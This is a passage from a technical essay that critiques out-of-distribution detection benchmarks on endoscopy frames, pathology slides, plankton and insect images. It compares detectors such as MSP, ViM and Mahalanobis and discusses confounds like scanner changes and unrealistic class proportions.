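|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 61.7% | 54.2% | 34.6% | 28.5% |
| SCALE | 61.2% | 42.5% | 13.3% | 47.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 64.2% | 61.2% | 40.9% | 31.2% |
| ViM | 68.4% | 83.3% | 91.7% | 50.0% |
| Multi-layer Mahalanobis | 96.7% | 94.8% | 99.9% | 100.0% |

ViM leads MSP by 57 points on the pigs but by only 7 on Cholec80. To catch 95% of the Cholec80 frames, MSP would have to flag 388 of the 427 familiar frames and ViM 361. Neither would be usable. (The benchmark's definition of FPR95 is ambiguous, but every endoscopy figure is a whole number of 427ths, so it must be the share of familiar frames wrongly flagged.)

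The multi-layer Mahalanobis detector would flag only 64 familiar frames, but it may not be responding to the instruments. Cholec80 comes from a different source, and most of its videos had a thick black border that Gutbrod and colleagues cropped away. The detector also learned to weight the network's layers from both familiar and novel images, and the benchmark's validation images come from the same datasets as its test images. Lee and Kang found that detectors fitted on novel images can learn to recognise the dataset.

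Gutbrod and colleagues could have run a cleaner test on frames they had excluded. They removed several instruments from the original hospital's videos because each had fewer than 80 training images. Those frames would have provided unfamiliar instruments filmed with the same hospital's equipment. There are few of them, but even a rough result would help separate the effect of the instrument from that of its surroundings.

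The classifier's average confidence was 94% when it labelled frames of robotic instruments from EndoSeg18 "grasper", but 79% when it gave familiar frames the same label. The features of the robotic instruments also cluster near those of the graspers. The classifier seems to use "grasper" for instruments that don't clearly belong to any other class, so a score based on its confidence rates robotic instruments as more familiar than real graspers.

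MSP's 28.5% on the polyp images partly reflects correct answers being scored as errors. Of the 1,000 images, 990 contain no surgical instrument, and "no instrument" is one of the training classes, so the classifier correctly gives them that label with high confidence. The familiar objects in ImageNet's test sets cause a similar problem. Someone using the system would still want a warning that the camera is in the wrong organ.

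The smoke test has another problem, which makes detectors look worse than they are. MSP's AUROC on frames with medium smoke is 23.8%, so it usually rates smoky frames as more familiar than clear ones. Gutbrod and colleagues point out that the smoke often lies away from the instrument, in areas that have little influence on the classifier. That could explain a score near 50% but not one far below it. A more likely cause is that the smoky test frames come from five operations, four of which supplied the classifier's training images, while all the clear test frames come from an operation not used in training. The smoky frames may look familiar because the classifier was trained on images of the same patients and instruments.

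### A new tumour or a new scanner

The cell slides allow a better separation of content and equipment. Two of the seven near-OOD groups contain new tumours from the same institution, with the same scanner and staining procedure as the training slides. The other five also differ in equipment or staining, and the two changed-but-familiar groups differ mainly in the scanner. Averaging AUROC within each kind gives:

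| Detector | New scanner only | New tumour only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 53.4% | 56.9% | 55.5% |
| SCALE | 53.4% | 57.2% | 55.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 58.0% | 56.9% | 63.5% |
| ViM | 59.7% | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 58.6% | 58.1% | 65.3% |
| Multi-layer Mahalanobis | 99.2% | 72.6% | 99.5% |

ViM beats MSP by 9.7 points when the tumour and the equipment both change, but trails it by 0.6 when only the tumour changes. In the second case, the nearest-neighbour score also loses its lead over MSP, and the single-layer Mahalanobis distance's lead shrinks to about a point, which means little with only 251 familiar images. Most of these detectors' advantage over MSP on cell slides therefore depends on a change of equipment or staining.

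The multi-layer detector still leads by almost 16 points when tested only on new tumours. This may be a real gain, although its use of novel validation images may also have helped. Gutbrod and colleagues attribute the detector's high overall score largely to its use of the network's early layers, where a change of equipment is more likely to show, and they mark its results as potentially misleading.

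None of the classifier's three classes refers to the type of tumour, so training did not require the network to learn features that distinguish tumours. Poor results on new tumours are therefore weaker evidence against these detectors than poor results on a new kind of cell would be. Detecting a new scanner is also useful to a hospital, because it can prevent errors if the classifier works badly on that scanner's images. It would not help when images of an unfamiliar tumour come from the usual scanner.

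### Plankton from the same water

In *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition*, Han, He and colleagues (2025) largely avoid the equipment problem by taking familiar and novel plankton from one collection of images from Daya Bay, near Shenzhen. They treated 54 of its 92 categories as familiar, including jellyfish that can clog a power station's cooling system. Another 26, mostly rarer or less important plankton, served as the near-OOD set. The remaining 12 were mainly bubbles, particles and body fragments. A fourth group consisted of seven unrelated datasets, including CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

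Some of the unseen plankton are very close to known ones. For example, the classifier was trained on egg-carrying animals labelled "*Oithona* sp. B", and the near-OOD set contains egg-carrying "*Oithona* sp. A". A few pairs are debatable, such as parts of the animal *Oikopleura*, which count as familiar, and *Oikopleura* itself, which counts as novel.

Han and colleagues tested 22 detectors on nine networks, training each network from scratch three times. The table gives average AUROC for a ResNet-50, with each detector's lead over MSP on unseen plankton and on ImageNet's near sets. The ImageNet figures come from OpenMIBOOD.

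| Detector | Unseen plankton | Bubbles and particles | Unrelated datasets | Lead, plankton | Lead, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 93.4% | 92.2% | 81.4% | – | – |
| Nearest neighbours | 94.9% | 94.9% | 98.3% | +1.5 | −4.9 |
| GEN | 94.6% | 92.3% | 73.2% | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| ViM | 94.0% | 97.0% | 100.0% | +0.6 | −3.9 |
| Temperature scaling | 93.9% | 92.5% | 80.3% | +0.5 | +1.1 |
| Max logit | 93.9% | 90.6% | 61.6% | +0.5 | +0.4 |
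| Mahalanobis | 85.6% | 93.3% | 100.0% | −7.8 | −20.6 |
| ReAct | 71.3% | 62.1% | 50.7% | −22.1 | +1.4 |
| ASH | 54.0% | 46.3% | 28.7% | −39.4 | +3.6 |

MSP detects new plankton more easily than house numbers or photographs of cats, so the labels "near" and "far" are again poor guides to difficulty. Detectors differ most on the unrelated datasets, which matter least in practice because an underwater camera will not encounter such images. An average over all three groups would favour ViM over the max logit mostly because of their results on those datasets.

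The paper's main results use the network on which each detector scores best. For unseen plankton, ViM scores 96.3% on a DenseNet-169, 1.9 points above MSP's 94.4% on a DenseNet-121. When both use the same network, ViM leads by only 0.6 points on the ResNet-50 and trails by 1.9 on a ResNet-18. Choosing the best network for each detector also requires the test labels. ViM leads more consistently on bubbles and particles, by 2.1 points on the ResNet-18, 4.8 on the ResNet-50 and 4.0 on a DenseNet-201.

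The performance of ASH, ReAct, SHE and GradNorm depended strongly on the network. ReAct scored 93.7% on unseen plankton with the ResNet-18 but 71.3% with the ResNet-50. The nearest-neighbour score and ViM were among the steadier methods. Krumpl and colleagues found a similar pattern when they changed only the training recipe on ImageNet, so ASH's collapse may have more to do with the network than with plankton.

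Han and colleagues also report that detection improves with closed-set accuracy, as Vaze and colleagues had found on standard datasets. The rank correlation was 0.67 for unseen plankton, 0.61 for bubbles and particles, and a statistically insignificant 0.25 for unrelated datasets. The evidence is weaker than the small p-values suggest, because the 20 data points come from combining five detectors with four networks and so include only four levels of accuracy. Three of the networks classify between 94.9% and 96.2% of the images correctly, and the fourth, a vision transformer, classifies 90.5% correctly, so the correlation may depend heavily on that one network.

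### Gains that do carry over

The plankton results give more reason than the medical ones to think that gains transfer to a different subject. Temperature scaling, GEN and the max logit each gain a modest 0.4 to 1.2 points on both ImageNet and unseen plankton.

A small gain in AUROC can also come with a larger gain at a particular threshold. With a threshold that accepts 95% of the known plankton, MSP on the DenseNet-121 misses 35.3% of the unseen plankton, and the max logit misses 23.9%. The improvement is 11.0 points on the ResNet-50 and 8.9 on the ResNet-18. Because the max logit needs no retraining, a monitoring programme could switch to it with almost no extra work. But when the threshold is set to catch 95% of unseen plankton, the max logit wrongly flags slightly more known plankton than MSP on two of the three networks. It is also slightly worse than MSP by this measure on ImageNet's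 near sets.

The reversal in medicine may be partly due to the ImageNet network used for comparison. OpenOOD's ImageNet ranking comes from a ResNet-50, on which the Mahalanobis distance works badly, but detectors from the same family ranked at or near the top in Rozumnyi and colleagues' tests. A hospital that followed the more recent ImageNet results would have started with the right family of detectors.

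Detector rankings also differ between medical images and plankton. Across the 21 detectors that both studies tested, the rank correlation between the medical average and unseen plankton on the ResNet-50 is −0.18, compared with 0.09 between ImageNet's near sets and the plankton. A plankton researcher would therefore learn as little from the medical ranking as from the ImageNet one.

ViM is the most defensible choice among the detectors that do not learn from novel images. It beats MSP on near-OOD images in all three medical benchmarks, and on bubbles and particles with each of the three plankton networks above. On ImageNet it gains 7.5 points on the far sets but loses 3.9 on the near ones. It similarly gains little or nothing when only the tumour or the kind of plankton changes.

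### Insects that look like their neighbours

This problem is hardest with insects. *Insect Identification in the Wild* (2024) lists three difficulties that occur together in field monitoring: many species have few images, some species look extremely similar, and conditions differ from those in the training data. A species that is new to a classifier may be common in the area. *CUBE* (2026) notes that local unknown species can share wing shapes, textures and colours with known ones, so they do not look anomalous.

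According to *TerraIncognita* (2025), a benchmark for species discovery, the Open-Insect benchmark divides familiar from novel species by geography and has a separate test set of insects that probably belong to undescribed species. Geographical splits match field practice better than random ones, because an ecologist who moves a camera to a new region will encounter that region's species together. The undescribed species also reduce the problem of prior exposure, because a pretrained network cannot have learned their names, although it may have seen unlabelled or mislabelled photographs of them.

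*CUBE* reports the best detection results to date on the C-America part of Open-Insect. Its method uses images of additional species, each of which people or models would typically confuse with only a few of the known species. The results show that methods designed for insects can improve detection, but not whether the leading ImageNet detectors work on insects. As with Outlier Exposure, some of the gain may depend on how closely the additional species resemble the test species.

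Biologists can also use DNA, which most image benchmarks leave out. *TerraIncognita* describes a model that combines photographs with DNA barcodes, short stretches of DNA used to identify species, and that performed well on both known and unseen species. DNA might separate two beetles that look the same, which a better score computed from the photograph cannot do.

### Curated images and natural rates

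In all of these tests, researchers still chose which novel images to include and how many. For the endoscopy benchmark, Gutbrod and colleagues kept only familiar frames with at most one instrument, not counting the access tube, and dropped those in which the instrument covered less than 0.5% of the picture. They also left out four groups of stroke scans because of their poor quality. These choices make the results easier to interpret, but a system in an operating theatre would have to handle frames like those removed.

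The proportions are even less realistic. The endoscopy test has 427 clear familiar frames, while its changed and novel sets average 25,350 frames. Gutbrod and colleagues acknowledge that familiar inputs are far more common in a clinic. The test's imbalance distorts precision-recall scores. On Cholec80, MSP has an AUROC of only 61.7%, but its AUPR is 99.6% when novel frames are the positive class and 1.0% when familiar frames are.

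If one frame in a hundred showed an unseen instrument, ViM set to catch 95% of those frames would also flag so many familiar ones that only 1.1% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 1% for flagging frames at random. The multi-layer Mahalanobis detector would reach 6.0%, assuming its Cholec80 score holds for new instruments filmed with the usual camera.

Single-frame test results may also understate what a working system could do. An instrument stays in view for many frames, so a system could wait for several low scores before raising an alarm. This would remove false alarms caused by a passing blur or reflection, but it would not help with an instrument that the classifier consistently mistakes for a grasper.

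An earlier competition, the Medical Out-of-Distribution Analysis Challenge, tested detectors on brain and abdominal scans with synthetic alterations and unseen conditions. Gutbrod and colleagues report that performance varied greatly between kinds of anomaly and that no method was robust enough for immediate clinical use. The competition was also a curated test. A prospective trial would have to record every input over a fixed period, count the alarms, and have someone check a sample of accepted images for missed cases.

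In plankton monitoring, the images to be rejected are not the rare ones, as is usually assumed, but the majority. Han and colleagues say that valuable plankton images are rare and that most of what the camera records is noise. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 images show known plankton and the rest show bubbles and particles. With the DenseNet-201 and a threshold that keeps 950 of the plankton images, MSP would also accept about 3,360 images of clutter and ViM about 1,240. Known plankton would make up 22% of the accepted images with MSP and 43% with ViM, a difference that anyone sorting them by hand would notice. It is less certain that this difference would last through a year of monitoring, because the same species can look quite different at another life stage, place or time.
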